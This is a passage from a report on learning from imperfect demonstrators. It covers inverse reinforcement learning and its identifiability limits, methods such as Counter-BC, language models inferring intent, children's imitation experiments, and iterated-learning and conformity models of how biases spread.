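The method worked well even with a very poor teacher. On problems from AIME, a hard math competition, a teacher that was right only 4% of the time helped raise a student's accuracy from 11% to 22%, compared with 23% for training on correct answers.

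To use this method, developers need access to the teacher's activations, which they don't have if the teacher is a person. They also need a set of questions with known answers, though these can be easier questions from another source. The trust scores became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues changed the task format, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

On moral questions, the method's results would depend on who supplied the known answers. If those people did not share the teacher's prejudice, the network might learn to give low scores to the teacher's prejudiced labels. If they did, the network would learn to treat those labels as correct and select them with high confidence.

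## Inferring what a flawed demonstrator was trying to do

A trainee who watches a waiter drop a tray does not learn to drop trays, because he can see what the waiter was trying to do. Some researchers want machines to learn in the same way, by working out the demonstrator's goal and pursuing it without copying the mistakes.

### How a learner infers a goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, and looks for behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. A typical method goes like this:

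- Record what the demonstrator did in each situation.
- Guess a reward function.
- Calculate how a person with those goals would have acted.
- Adjust the guess until the calculated actions resemble the recorded ones.
- Have the agent plan for itself how to earn the most reward.

The third step needs an assumption about how people get from goals to actions. Even with the right assumption and perfect knowledge of the behavior, several reward functions usually fit, according to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). The usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that people mostly choose well but sometimes slip at random, and slip less often when more is at stake:

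- probability of an action ∝ *e*^(value of the action)

If 30% of the customers who receive too much change keep it, the formula makes returning the money more valuable than keeping it by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. An agent that pursues this goal returns the money every time. If 60% keep it, keeping the money is more valuable by 0.41, and the agent always keeps it. In a choice this simple, inferring the goal has the same result as copying the most common act.

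The two methods differ in new situations. An agent that infers that the goal is to return money might hand in a lost wallet, even though it never saw anyone do so. If it infers instead that the goal is to keep money, it might pocket the wallet, which spreads the flaw to a situation the demonstrations did not cover.

A model that allows only for random error therefore discounts random lapses but treats a consistent vice as a goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Such a model could predict the smoking very well and still infer that this person wants to smoke.

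### Why more data does not help

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of experiences. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the goal inference problem and says it is wide open.

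The table predicts everything the person will do, so the most accurate model copies the person exactly, including the mistakes. To do better than the person, the learner has to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes. It can't learn this from predictive accuracy, because a model that mislabels the mistakes can predict just as well. Christiano thinks simple assumptions about error are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

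Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns goals into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The learner knows the behavior, π, and looks for a pair that satisfies

- *p*(*R*) = π

For any behavior and any goal, some planner produces that behavior when given that goal. The proof is a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever goal it is given.

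When several explanations fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person has no goals and acts from fixed habit.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what he does, and he always succeeds.
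- The person's only goal is to avoid doing exactly what he does, and he always fails.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behavior, which every explanation has to include. A sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person has the reverse goals and acts against them.

The proof assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, and someone could invent a language where the proof fails. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than these three. It would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

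People reject the three short explanations because they already have ideas about what humans want and what mistakes humans make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these ideas normative assumptions and conclude that a learner cannot get them by observing behavior. The theorem does not establish how many of these assumptions a learner needs, and a few might be enough.

### A manager who rejects foreign names

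Suppose a manager scores job applicants out of 100 and hires everyone who gets at least 60. His scores are accurate, except that he takes 10 points off for a foreign-sounding name. He may be using names to guess who is foreign, and dislike working with foreigners enough to give up 10 points of ability to avoid it. Or he may only want the best staff, and wrongly believe that people with such names are worse at the job.

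Both explanations fit every decision he has made, but an assistant trying to correct his mistakes would act very differently depending on which explanation it believed.

| Applicant who deserves 65 points | Manager | Assistant, if he wants to avoid foreigners | Assistant, if he wants the best staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigner with a foreign-sounding name | rejects | rejects | hires |
| Foreigner with an English-sounding name | hires | rejects | hires |
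| English person with a foreign-sounding name | rejects | hires | hires |

If the assistant believes the manager wants the best staff, it ends the discrimination. If it believes he wants to avoid foreigners, it discriminates more thoroughly than he does, perhaps by checking where applicants were born. An assistant that only copied his decisions would have hired the foreigner with the English-sounding name.

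By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, it is also possible that he wants weak, foreign staff and always does the opposite of what he wants. Most people would dismiss this immediately, but his decisions are no evidence against it.

### Building in known weaknesses

One approach is to tell the learner how people typically go wrong. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures the person's impatience.

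For example, let *k* be 1, and suppose a vegetarian café is worth 10 to someone and a donut shop 6. When the café is five steps away and the donut shop three, their discounted values are 1.67 and 1.5, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes the donut shop. At its door, the shop's value is 6 and the café, now two steps away, has a discounted value of 3.3, so she goes into the shop. A person who foresees this might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

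Evans and colleagues gave their program three trips by the same simulated person, who ended up at a donut shop twice and once took the long way to the café. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed the café trip to random error. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This only weakly supports the program's answer, though people in another of the experiments rated temptation as the best explanation for such detours.

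The long route matters because people who see their own conduct as a weakness sometimes take precautions against it. If the manager asks a colleague to cover the names before he reads the applications, he probably regards his reaction to the names as a mistake, though he might only be afraid of a lawsuit.

A program of this kind can find only the weaknesses that its designers thought of, and assuming the wrong weakness can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because it takes longer than expected. A learner that models only impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

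### Learning the weaknesses from known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around small grids in search of rewards. Six made no random errors: one was perfect, two were impatient in different ways, one was short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. In one method, they trained a neural network on 7,000 examples labelled with the demonstrator's goal, then used what it had learned about the demonstrator's planning to infer the goal in 1,000 others.

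Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

| What the learner assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67% |
| Plans well, with random error | 80% |
| Plans as in the examples with known goals | 90% |
| Starts out as a perfect planner, adjusted to fit the data | 86% |
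| Nothing at the start, adjusted to fit the data | 3% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect a result like the 3%. The learner found almost nothing useful when it had neither known goals nor an assumption that the demonstrator was roughly competent.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed that, with a perfect demonstrator, the learned planner reached 87% while an exact planning formula reached 98%. They thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact formula averaged only 72% across all 12 demonstrators. Its average was low because it fell to about 9% with two of the noisy ones, though a formula that allowed for noise might have done better.

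The method assumes that people have the same bias in different tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Applying it to the manager would require a task where his goal is beyond doubt, such as choosing a surgeon for his own heart operation. If he also marks down surgeons with foreign names, he probably misjudges the ability of people with such names. If he doesn't, dislike is a more likely explanation for his hiring. But that inference could be wrong, because he may have picked up a false belief about foreign salespeople and none about foreign surgeons.

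### Asking people and testing them

Asking a demonstrator what he wants is often easier than inferring it. The smoker can say that he wants to quit. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot identifies things that a person may have neglected in his demonstrations and asks him to demonstrate again while paying attention to them. It then relies more on the new demonstrations for those points. For instance, a person who has been moving cups too close to a laptop can show how he moves them when he is thinking about the laptop.

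What demonstrators say can also reveal more about their intentions than what they do. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), people explained team tactics aloud while demonstrating them. A model that takes both images and text generally captured what they said, but often failed to infer their intentions from the video. The programs it wrote from these first demonstrations were about 70% correct on average, with large differences between participants.

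What people say needs interpreting too. A manager who dislikes foreigners has reason to claim he only wants the best staff. Even sincere people have blind spots about their biases, and their reports of their values can change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. Asking what someone would endorse on reflection may filter out passing moods, but the answer can still depend on who guides the reflection and how.

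The learner could also run a test. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results. If the person fails to notice half of his successes, he behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed half as often. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can't tell these two people apart, however long he watches, and their classifiers were right 50% of the time.

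Confirmation bias is easier to expose. An observer can make the person's favorite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a person who explains away bad results keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart quite reliably. The test can miss fixed biases like the unnoticed successes. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures would be far too disruptive for real users and that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

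An honest version of the test would show the manager how well foreign employees had done at similar firms. If he then stopped marking them down, he had probably been acting on a false belief. If he didn't, he might dislike foreigners or be explaining the evidence away.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) offers a more encouraging result about learning from observation. It shows that yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty can reveal exactly how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another, even if the person does not decide optimally. A manager's hiring decisions could show how many good applicants he would turn away to avoid one bad hire. But this too works only under certain conditions, and the theorem implies that decisions alone can't confirm that those conditions hold.

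### When errors scatter around one intention

Inference is much easier when all the demonstrators are attempting the same thing and err in different ways. Sagheb and Losey (2025) designed a method for this case, Counter-BC, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. It assumes that each recorded action is the intended action plus an error, so it also considers all actions within a distance Δ of the recorded one. Training then favors a policy that stays within that distance of the recordings and is confident about what to do in each situation. If Δ is zero, this is ordinary behavioral cloning. A larger Δ lets the robot depart further from what people did to find a simpler pattern.

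Sagheb and Losey had 20 people use a joystick to play air hockey with a robot arm for two minutes each. The players sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-center. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each of four methods 50 times, on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. On average, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with ordinary cloning or two other methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations.

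In computer tests, Counter-BC outperformed ordinary cloning by 10% at crossing an intersection, 39% at balancing a pole, 21% at moving a can and 2,370% in a racing game. The last figure probably means that ordinary cloning made very little progress in the game. When simulated demonstrators usually acted perfectly but sometimes made a random error, a method that favors the most common action occasionally beat Counter-BC. If Δ was too large, Counter-BC could do worse than ordinary cloning because it smoothed away important details.

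The method cannot detect an error that always goes in the same direction. If every driver passes cyclists at 60 centimeters, the simplest pattern in the recordings is to pass at that distance. The method might even remove good behavior. If a driver slows down slightly on a short stretch outside a school, the method may treat the change as a small error in an otherwise steady speed. Sagheb and Losey also warn that if demonstrators have different goals, the robot will probably learn only one of those goals. Choosing better drivers, as Tesla did, has a similar weakness when they all share the same bad habit.

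### Language models as judges of intent

Recent systems often use a language model to infer what the demonstrator intended. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot that looks for one intention behind a handful of demonstrations, writes it as a small program, and then plans how to carry it out in a new scene. In *GIFT* (2026), a language model inferred people's intentions from possibly flawed demonstrations on a real robot arm, and the results were about as good as in simulation. After an example in which someone put away a diamond ring, the system treated a laptop as another valuable to store.

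A language model has probably absorbed many of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann call for from human writing, so it is unlikely to suggest that the manager wants weak staff and always fails to get them. This may be the most practical answer to their theorem. But the model will also have absorbed common prejudices and excuses. A model trained on text from the 1920s might describe the manager's dislike of foreigners as ordinary prudence.

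Language models also misread behavior. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that they infer human preferences even from behavior that gives no evidence of them. One of its studies presented models with people's preference for one of two equally valuable currencies, then tested whether the models judged a fixed sum more attractive in that currency.

A robot that learns from another model's interpretation of a demonstrator's intentions also learns that model's mistakes. In *Act with Intent* (2026), a robot learns intentions that another model inferred from successful demonstrations. According to the paper, the system has no way to recognize that an intent is wrong and cannot accept a correction about what it should be trying to do.

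### Weakness and bad values

Even a learner that always identified the demonstrator's goal correctly would correct only wrongdoing that conflicts with the demonstrator's own values. It would correct the bias of a manager who wants to treat applicants fairly but misjudges some because of their names, but not the discrimination of a manager who values keeping foreigners out. Reflection would help with the second manager only if he came to reject that value, and some people endorse their prejudices more firmly after thinking about them.

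The father from the start of this report might be ashamed of snapping at waiters but feel entitled to the money he saves by cheating on his taxes. A son who understood his father perfectly and adopted his goals would be polite to waiters, but he would also cheat on his taxes more skillfully than his father does.

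## Children who watch adults behave badly

A child starts imitating his father long before he can work out what his father wants. Psychologists have used two kinds of experiment to test what children learn from adults who behave badly. In some, the child can copy the bad act itself. In others, the adult first does something unkind and then demonstrates something harmless, and the experimenters test whether the child still wants to learn from that adult.

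### The doll experiment

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, studied 72 children aged three to almost six at Stanford University's nursery school. They put children who were about equally aggressive in everyday play into groups of three. They then randomly assigned one child in each group to see an aggressive adult, one to see a quiet adult and one to see neither.

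Each child who saw an adult sat in one corner of a room, making pictures with potato prints and stickers, while the adult put together a construction toy in the opposite corner. The quiet adults did this for the full ten minutes. The aggressive ones began attacking a five-foot inflatable doll after about a minute. They sat on it and punched its nose, hit it on the head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room. They also shouted things like "Sock him in the nose". Bandura and colleagues chose unusual acts because children punch such dolls anyway. A child who later sat on the doll and punched its nose had almost certainly learned it from the adult.

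Next, the experimenter let every child play with attractive toys for about two minutes, then took the toys away and said she was saving them for other children. She did this to make the children slightly angry. Each child then spent 20 minutes in another room with a smaller doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons, a tea set and other toys. The adult from the first room was not there. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behavior in 240 intervals of five seconds.

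| What the child had seen | Girls' average score for copied physical attacks | Boys' average score |
|---|---|---|
| A woman attacking the doll | 5.5 | 12.4 |
| A man attacking the doll | 7.2 | 25.8 |
| A quiet woman | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| A quiet man | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| No adult | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Of the 24 children who saw an attack, 22 copied some of the adult's unusual acts. About a third also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella". None of the children who hadn't seen an attack made these remarks.

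The boys who had seen a man attack the doll copied him most, but even they did so in only about 11% of the intervals, while he had spent about 90% of his time attacking it. The comparison is a little unfair because he was following instructions and they had a roomful of other toys.

Ordinary punching did not clearly differ between the groups. Children who had seen an attack and children who had seen no adult both averaged a score of about 13. The demonstration taught children new ways to attack the doll without making them punch it more. Quiet adults also had some influence. Girls who had watched one averaged 0.5 for hitting other objects with the mallet, compared with 13.1 for girls who had seen no adult.

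### Is hitting a doll aggression?

One objection to the experiment is that a doll which springs back up after every blow may look made for hitting. The punching scores support this objection, because children punched the doll freely even when no adult had shown them how. In *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, McCarthy and Elson (2018) define aggression as behavior meant to harm someone who wants to avoid it. By that definition, hitting a doll is aggression only if the child thinks the doll wants to avoid being harmed.

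The narrator of Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, apparently Bandura himself, replies that researchers have to test the learning of aggression on simulated targets. Nobody would have bombardiers bomb San Francisco, he says, to find out how well they have learned their job. This is a fair defense of the experiment as a test of learning. But a bombardier knows that the practice target stands for a real one, whereas a four-year-old may see the doll as just a doll. The experiment showed that children learn how to attack from watching an adult, but not that they would attack another child.

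In later versions, children copied the adult less when they saw the adult punished, as Galanaki and Malafantis (2022) recount in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*. But they had still learned the acts. When Bandura offered rewards for reproducing them in a 1965 experiment, the children who had seen the punishment could do so about as well as the others. A child may therefore learn a flaw without showing it, and may show it later if there is more reason to.

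Galanaki and Malafantis suspect that the children imitated the adults out of fear, a process psychoanalysts call identification with the aggressor, but they acknowledge having no data to support this. Bandura and colleagues preferred a simpler explanation. Watching seemed to be enough, because children in an earlier study had copied aggression equally from a warm adult and a cold one.

### Copying actions that do nothing

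Children copy more than aggression. In a typical experiment, an adult performs several actions that plainly do nothing, such as tapping a transparent box with a stick, before taking a reward out of the box. Three- and four-year-olds usually repeat the useless actions too, which psychologists call over-imitation. Adults also do it, but researchers have found no sign of it in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans, which go straight for the reward.

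One explanation for why children copy useless actions is that copying everything is a good rule for a beginner. Most things that adults do deliberately have a purpose, even if a child can't see it yet, and the child can drop the useless parts later. Another explanation is social: children may copy an adult to be like that person, or because they think this is how people are supposed to do the task. Children who have seen a quicker method still perform the useless actions if the adult who taught them stays in the room, which supports the social explanation.

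*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) tested a theory that combines the two. According to this theory, children at first copy without thinking, especially when an action touches the box and looks as if it might do something. Once they notice another way, they consider whether to keep copying, and their feelings about the adult begin to matter. If this is right, children should copy a nasty adult as readily as a kind one until they see an alternative.

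### The adult who tore up a picture

Schleihauf and Hoehl tested 89 children in Germany, averaging about five and a half years old. In the two main groups, each child sat coloring with three adults. One adult proudly showed her finished picture to the others. A second tore it up and threw it in the trash, and a third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture.

The child then saw a transparent box of golden marbles, which could be exchanged for stickers. The adult who had torn the picture showed one group of children how to get a marble out, and the helper showed the other group. The demonstrator clapped, pushed a lever, tapped a magnetic rod against her palm three times and pressed a button, none of which had any effect. Then she put the rod into the box and pulled out a marble. She told the child to do it however they liked, and the adults left the room.

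After the child took a marble, the other adult showed that the rod was enough by itself, and the child had another turn alone. A third group, who had seen neither the torn picture nor a demonstration, had one turn with the box.

| Who demonstrated the useless actions | Number of children | Useless actions at first (out of 4) | After the other adult showed the quick way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult who tore the picture | 33 | 1.61 | 0.97 |
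| The helper | 28 | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| Nobody | 28 | 0.60 | – |

At first, both groups performed significantly more useless actions than the children who had seen no demonstration, and did not differ significantly from each other. After seeing the quick way, the children who had learned from the helper still performed significantly more useless actions than the untaught children, but those who had learned from the adult who tore the picture did not. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children copy anyone at first, but favor the kinder adult once they know the quick way.

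The evidence for this preference is weak. The two groups did not differ significantly in the second test either, and the gap between them was smaller than in the first (0.24 actions, compared with 0.53). If children began to care about the adult's character only after seeing the alternative, the gap should have grown. Schleihauf and Hoehl acknowledge that their statistical test did not detect such a change, and suggest that it might have if the adults had stayed in the room.

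Their more secure finding is that copying fell by about 40% in both groups after the second demonstration. They estimated with a statistical model that the chance of a child copying any one useless action fell from 44% to 18%. But no group had a second turn without seeing the quick way, so some children may have copied less because they were bored with clapping.

Children were more likely to perform the actions that touched the box (56%) than the clapping and tapping (10%), as the theory predicts. But half of the children who had seen no demonstration also pushed the lever, so some of the box-touching came from curiosity.

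### Do young children judge the adult at all?

Other researchers have looked for the same preference in younger children, with mixed results. In one study, 16-month-old infants adopted the food preferences of a helpful character but not those of an unhelpful one. In *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents*, Vaporova and Zmyj (2020) found no such selectivity when the children had to copy actions.

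In one study, 55 infants, aged 9 or 14 months, and 34 four-year-olds watched videos of a puppet trying to open a box with a toy inside. One toy cow helped lift the lid, and another jumped on the box and slammed it shut. Afterward, one of the cows took a mitten off a toy mouse, shook it and put it back on. Four-year-olds copied an average of 1.56 of these three actions when the helpful cow did this and 1.64 when the unhelpful cow did. The infants didn't copy the helpful cow more either.

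When Vaporova and Zmyj asked the four-year-olds which cow had helped, only 17 of the 32 whose answers they analyzed got it right, about as many as would by guessing. The cows looked alike except for the color of their shirts, and many of the children probably treated them alike because they had mixed them up. Only 27 of the four-year-olds took part in the copying task, so the study could also have missed a real difference of nearly one action.

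When offered both cows, the infants didn't prefer the helper; 23 of 52 chose it. This result failed to replicate well-known experiments by Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues, who had reported that infants only a few months old prefer characters who help others. Vaporova and Zmyj list several other failed replications and some successful ones. In a 2018 analysis that pooled the studies, about 68% of young children chose the helper, but there were signs that negative results had gone unpublished and that the outcome depended on which laboratory ran the study.

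In 37 laboratories, Lucca and colleagues (2025) have since repeated one of the original experiments, in which infants watch a character help or hinder another's climb up a hill. About 49% of the infants chose the helper. The claim that infants judge others' conduct in their first year now looks doubtful, at least as far as this test can measure it. Older children do judge others' conduct. Three-year-olds, for example, avoid helping an adult they have seen harm someone. It is still unclear how much such judgments affect what children copy.

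### Bad behavior in one's own group

A demonstrator's group can influence whether children imitate them more than their behavior does. In *Children imitate antisocial in-group members*, Wilks, Kirby and Nielsen (2018) assigned children aged four to eight to arbitrary groups. The children saw members of their own group and of another group behave kindly or unkindly, for instance by sharing or refusing to share. They then saw each group complete a task in a different but equally efficient way. Most children copied their own group's way, even if its members had behaved badly.

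In *A cross-cultural investigation of children's willingness to imitate prosocial and antisocial groups*, Wilks, Redshaw and colleagues (2019) compared children in Brisbane and in Borroloola, a remote town in northern Australia. Children in Borroloola copied useless actions more faithfully, but whether the demonstrator had behaved well or badly made no difference in either place.

Loyalty can also outweigh evidence that another method works better. Li, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Group conquers efficacy*, put Chinese preschoolers in a yellow or a blue team and showed them two people turning on a music box with different buttons. The other team's member used a button that worked every time, while the child's teammate used one that failed half the time. Even so, 75% of the six-year-olds pressed their teammate's button. The four-year-olds were split, with 54% pressing it. When both demonstrators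 belonged to the child's team, 88% of the six-year-olds and 71% of the four-year-olds chose the button that always worked, so most children had understood the difference.

Children who feel shut out may copy even more. Watson-Jones and colleagues, in *In-Group Ostracism Increases High-Fidelity Imitation in Early Childhood*, had 176 five- and six-year-olds play a computer ball game in which the other players either included them or left them out. Children whose own group left them out copied a social convention more exactly than children whose own group included them, perhaps hoping to be let back in.

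In all these studies, the children could copy only harmless behavior, such as an odd way of opening a box. Misch and Dunham (2021), in *(Peer) Group influence on children's prosocial and antisocial behavior*, studied whether children would copy unkindness. They found that conformity to antisocial behavior was low overall and limited to the younger children watching other children. They contrast this with Wilks and colleagues' results, but the two sets of results are compatible if children copy a badly behaved group's harmless habits more readily than its bad behavior.

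### Deeds against words

Parents often tell children to behave better than they do themselves. The textbook chapter *Other Types of Learning*, from Lumen Learning, states that "Do as I say, not as I do" is not an effective way to teach. The classic experiments on this topic are about giving to charity.

In 1970, James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published experiments in which children watched an adult play a game and then either give away some of the winnings or keep them all. The adult also spoke in favor of giving, in favor of keeping, or about something unrelated. When the children played and won, their giving followed what the adult had done, and what the adult had said made little difference.

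J. Philippe Rushton (1975) used a similar design with children aged 7 to 11 and tested them again about two months later. The adult's example still affected how much they gave.

When an adult praises generosity but keeps everything, children therefore seem to copy what the adult does rather than what the adult says. But these adults were strangers who gave a short speech. A parent's words may have more effect, because a parent can explain over several years why giving matters and can praise or scold the child. Two months is also a small part of a childhood, though it is a long time for a single game to have an effect.

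### At home and among playmates

Studies of everyday life give less clear results than experiments do. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, which followed children over time, found that children's aggression toward other children was significantly related to their playmates' behavior but not to their parents' reports of their own aggression. The correlation between playmates was 0.77 for tugging at toys and 0.20 for physical force.

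Neither result is strong evidence about imitation. Parents may not report their aggression honestly, and two children pulling at the same toy will both score high for tugging even if neither learned it from the other.

According to Lumen Learning, about 30% of abused children later become abusive. If that is right, most of them do not copy even a severe fault that they experienced firsthand. Measuring how much abuse raises the risk would require the rate among people who were not abused. Parents and children also share genes and often poverty, so some of the resemblance may not come from watching.

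Children can also learn where a behavior is allowed along with the behavior itself. Bandura and colleagues describe earlier research on very aggressive boys, whose parents punished aggression toward themselves but encouraged it toward people outside the home. The boys held back with their parents and attacked others, much as the selective liar is honest with friends but lies to other people.

### What makes a child leave something out

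Seeing another way to do the same thing has the best support as a way to reduce copying, since copying fell in both of Schleihauf and Hoehl's groups. It didn't seem to matter much whether a kind or an unkind adult set the better example. Loyalty to a group can weaken this effect, as it did with Li's six-year-olds, but probably not if the group's method never works. In another study that Li and colleagues describe, preschoolers stopped following a majority after its method failed three times in a row.

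The demonstrator's character seems to matter much less, so a child may well copy the table manners of a cruel relative they dislike. The experiments that varied character found small effects or none, though several had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect.

Children are more selective about whom they copy when one person follows the local rules and another doesn't. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two women. One cut paper with scissors and ate with a fork, and the other cut a banana with the scissors and combed her hair with the fork. The women then built towers in slightly different ways. Twelve children used neither woman's method, and 26 of the other 33 copied the conventional woman. The other woman behaved oddly rather than badly, so the children may have doubted that she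 knew how things are done.

The doll experiment showed hints of the same thing. Boys copied physical attacks about twice as much from a man as from a woman, and one of them objected, "That's not the way for a lady to behave." Another said of the man, "Al's a good socker." Only six boys saw each adult attack the doll, so the numbers are unreliable, but the remarks suggest the boys thought fighting was normal for men.

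A fault that everyone around the child shares is therefore the hardest to filter out. If one uncle cheats at cards, the child can see other people play fairly and hear them complain about him. But if the whole family jokes about foreigners, the child sees no other way to behave, and the jokes come from his own group and seem normal. Nobody has tested this case experimentally, but the child would probably copy the jokes.

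## Biases passed along chains of learners

A child who picks up his family's jokes about foreigners may one day tell them to his own children. In a chain like this, each learner becomes the next one's demonstrator, and a change too small to notice in one step can become large after ten. The chain can lose a fault that the first demonstrator had or develop a new one.

### Drifting toward what learners expect

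Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. They wanted to explain how languages change, but their mathematics applies to any rule that people infer from one another's behavior. In iterated learning, the first learner watches a demonstrator, infers a rule from what he sees, and acts on it. The second learner watches the first, and so on.

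Each learner has a prior, which is how likely each belief seems to him before he sees any evidence. He then updates it by Bayes' rule:

- probability of a belief after the evidence ∝ prior × probability of the evidence if the belief is right

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to mean anything that makes one belief easier to adopt than another, such as a limited memory or things learned elsewhere, so a prior need not be inborn.

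Suppose the people in a village follow one of two rules. Some help anyone who asks, and others help only their neighbors. Everyone breaks their own rule 5% of the time. Each learner sees one request for help, and half of all requests come from neighbors. Learners have a prior of 0.7 for the neighbors-only rule, but the first demonstrator helps everyone. The first learner may see one of three things:

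- A neighbor asks (50% of the time). Both rules predict the same response, so the probability of the neighbors-only rule stays at 0.7.
- A stranger asks and gets help (47.5%). The probability falls to 0.05 × 0.7 / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3), or 0.11.
- A stranger asks and the demonstrator slips and refuses (2.5%). The probability rises to 0.98.

The average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each case happens, is 0.43. If learners adopt each rule with the probability they give it, the first learner has a 43% chance of helping only neighbors, although his demonstrator helped everyone. If learners always adopt the rule they consider more likely, the chance is about 53%, because they choose the neighbors-only rule whenever the request gives no evidence about which rule the demonstrator follows.

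| Learner | Chance of helping only neighbors, if learners draw a rule in proportion to its probability | If learners pick the likelier rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 53% |
| Second | 59% | 76% |
| Third | 66% | 87% |
| Fifth | 69% | 94% |
| Eventually | 70% | 95% |

The learners who draw in proportion end up at their own prior of 70%, and would have even if the first demonstrator had refused every stranger. His example is a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior affects every learner in the chain. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens for any set of beliefs and any amount of evidence per learner, as long as the learners share a prior and the chain can't get permanently stuck on one belief.

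The learners who pick the likelier rule exaggerate their prior from 70% to 95%. They would reach the same 95% if their prior were only 51%, so a slight leaning can become nearly universal. But if every request came from a stranger, these learners would eventually split evenly between the two rules, even though their prior favors one.

Drift can also remove a fault. If the villagers' prior favored helping everyone, a selfish first demonstrator would have no lasting influence. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) simulated learners who could pass on only a compressed message. The learners' messages usually drifted toward making the possible outcomes look more equally likely than they were, which happened to help when the outcomes really were fairly close to equally likely.

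Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the drift in people. Participants learned how one quantity depends on another from the previous person's answers. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains settled within four learners on a straight-line relationship in which both quantities rise together, whatever the first person had seen. This bias is morally harmless, but the same mathematics applies to a belief about strangers.

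Real villages should drift much more slowly than the one in the table, because a child in a real village sees hundreds of requests for help rather than one. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves, for one standard kind of learning problem, that a chain can stay close to the first teacher's belief if each learner gets enough examples. Children also watch many people and have experiences of their own, so the outcome does not depend on the prior alone.

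### Copying the majority, the successful and the admired

A learner with many possible demonstrators has to choose among them. In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted equations from population genetics to study how such choices change a culture. One rule they described is conformity, in which learners adopt the majority's behavior at a higher rate than its share of the population.

Suppose each new trader in a market watches three others. If two of the three cheat their customers, a trader who copied one of them at random would have a 2/3 chance of becoming a cheat. Conformity raises this to (2 + *D*)/3. If only one of the three cheats, it lowers the chance from 1/3 to (1 − *D*)/3. *D* measures the strength of conformity and runs from 0 to 1. If *p* is the share of traders who cheat now, averaging over all possible groups of three gives the share in the next generation:

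- *p*′ = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

If 60% of traders cheat and *D* is 0.5, the share who cheat in the next generation is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 62.4%. After ten generations it is about 97%. If 40% cheat at the start instead, the share falls to about 3% over the same period.

Conformity therefore protects whatever most people already do, and a harmful practice that starts with a few people needs some other help to spread. Profit can provide it. If cheats earn more, and new traders tend to copy the richest people in the market, a simple way to include this is to add a term *B* for the pull of success:

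- *p*′ = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*) × [*D*(2*p* − 1) + *B*]

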